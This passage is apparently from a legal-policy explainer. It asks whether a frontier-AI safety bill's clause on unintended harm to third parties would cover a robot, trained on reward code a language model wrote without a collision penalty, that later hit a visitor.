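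The visitor is certainly a third party, but the clause as reported might not help them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as setting safety requirements for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The policy that drove the robot into the visitor is a small network trained for that one robot, so its developer would probably fall outside the bill. The language model may well be a frontier model, but it only wrote the reward code that the engineer asked for. A court would have to decide whether leaving out a collision penalty is an unintended action against someone the robot hits months later. The clause would apply much more naturally if a frontier model were driving the robot.
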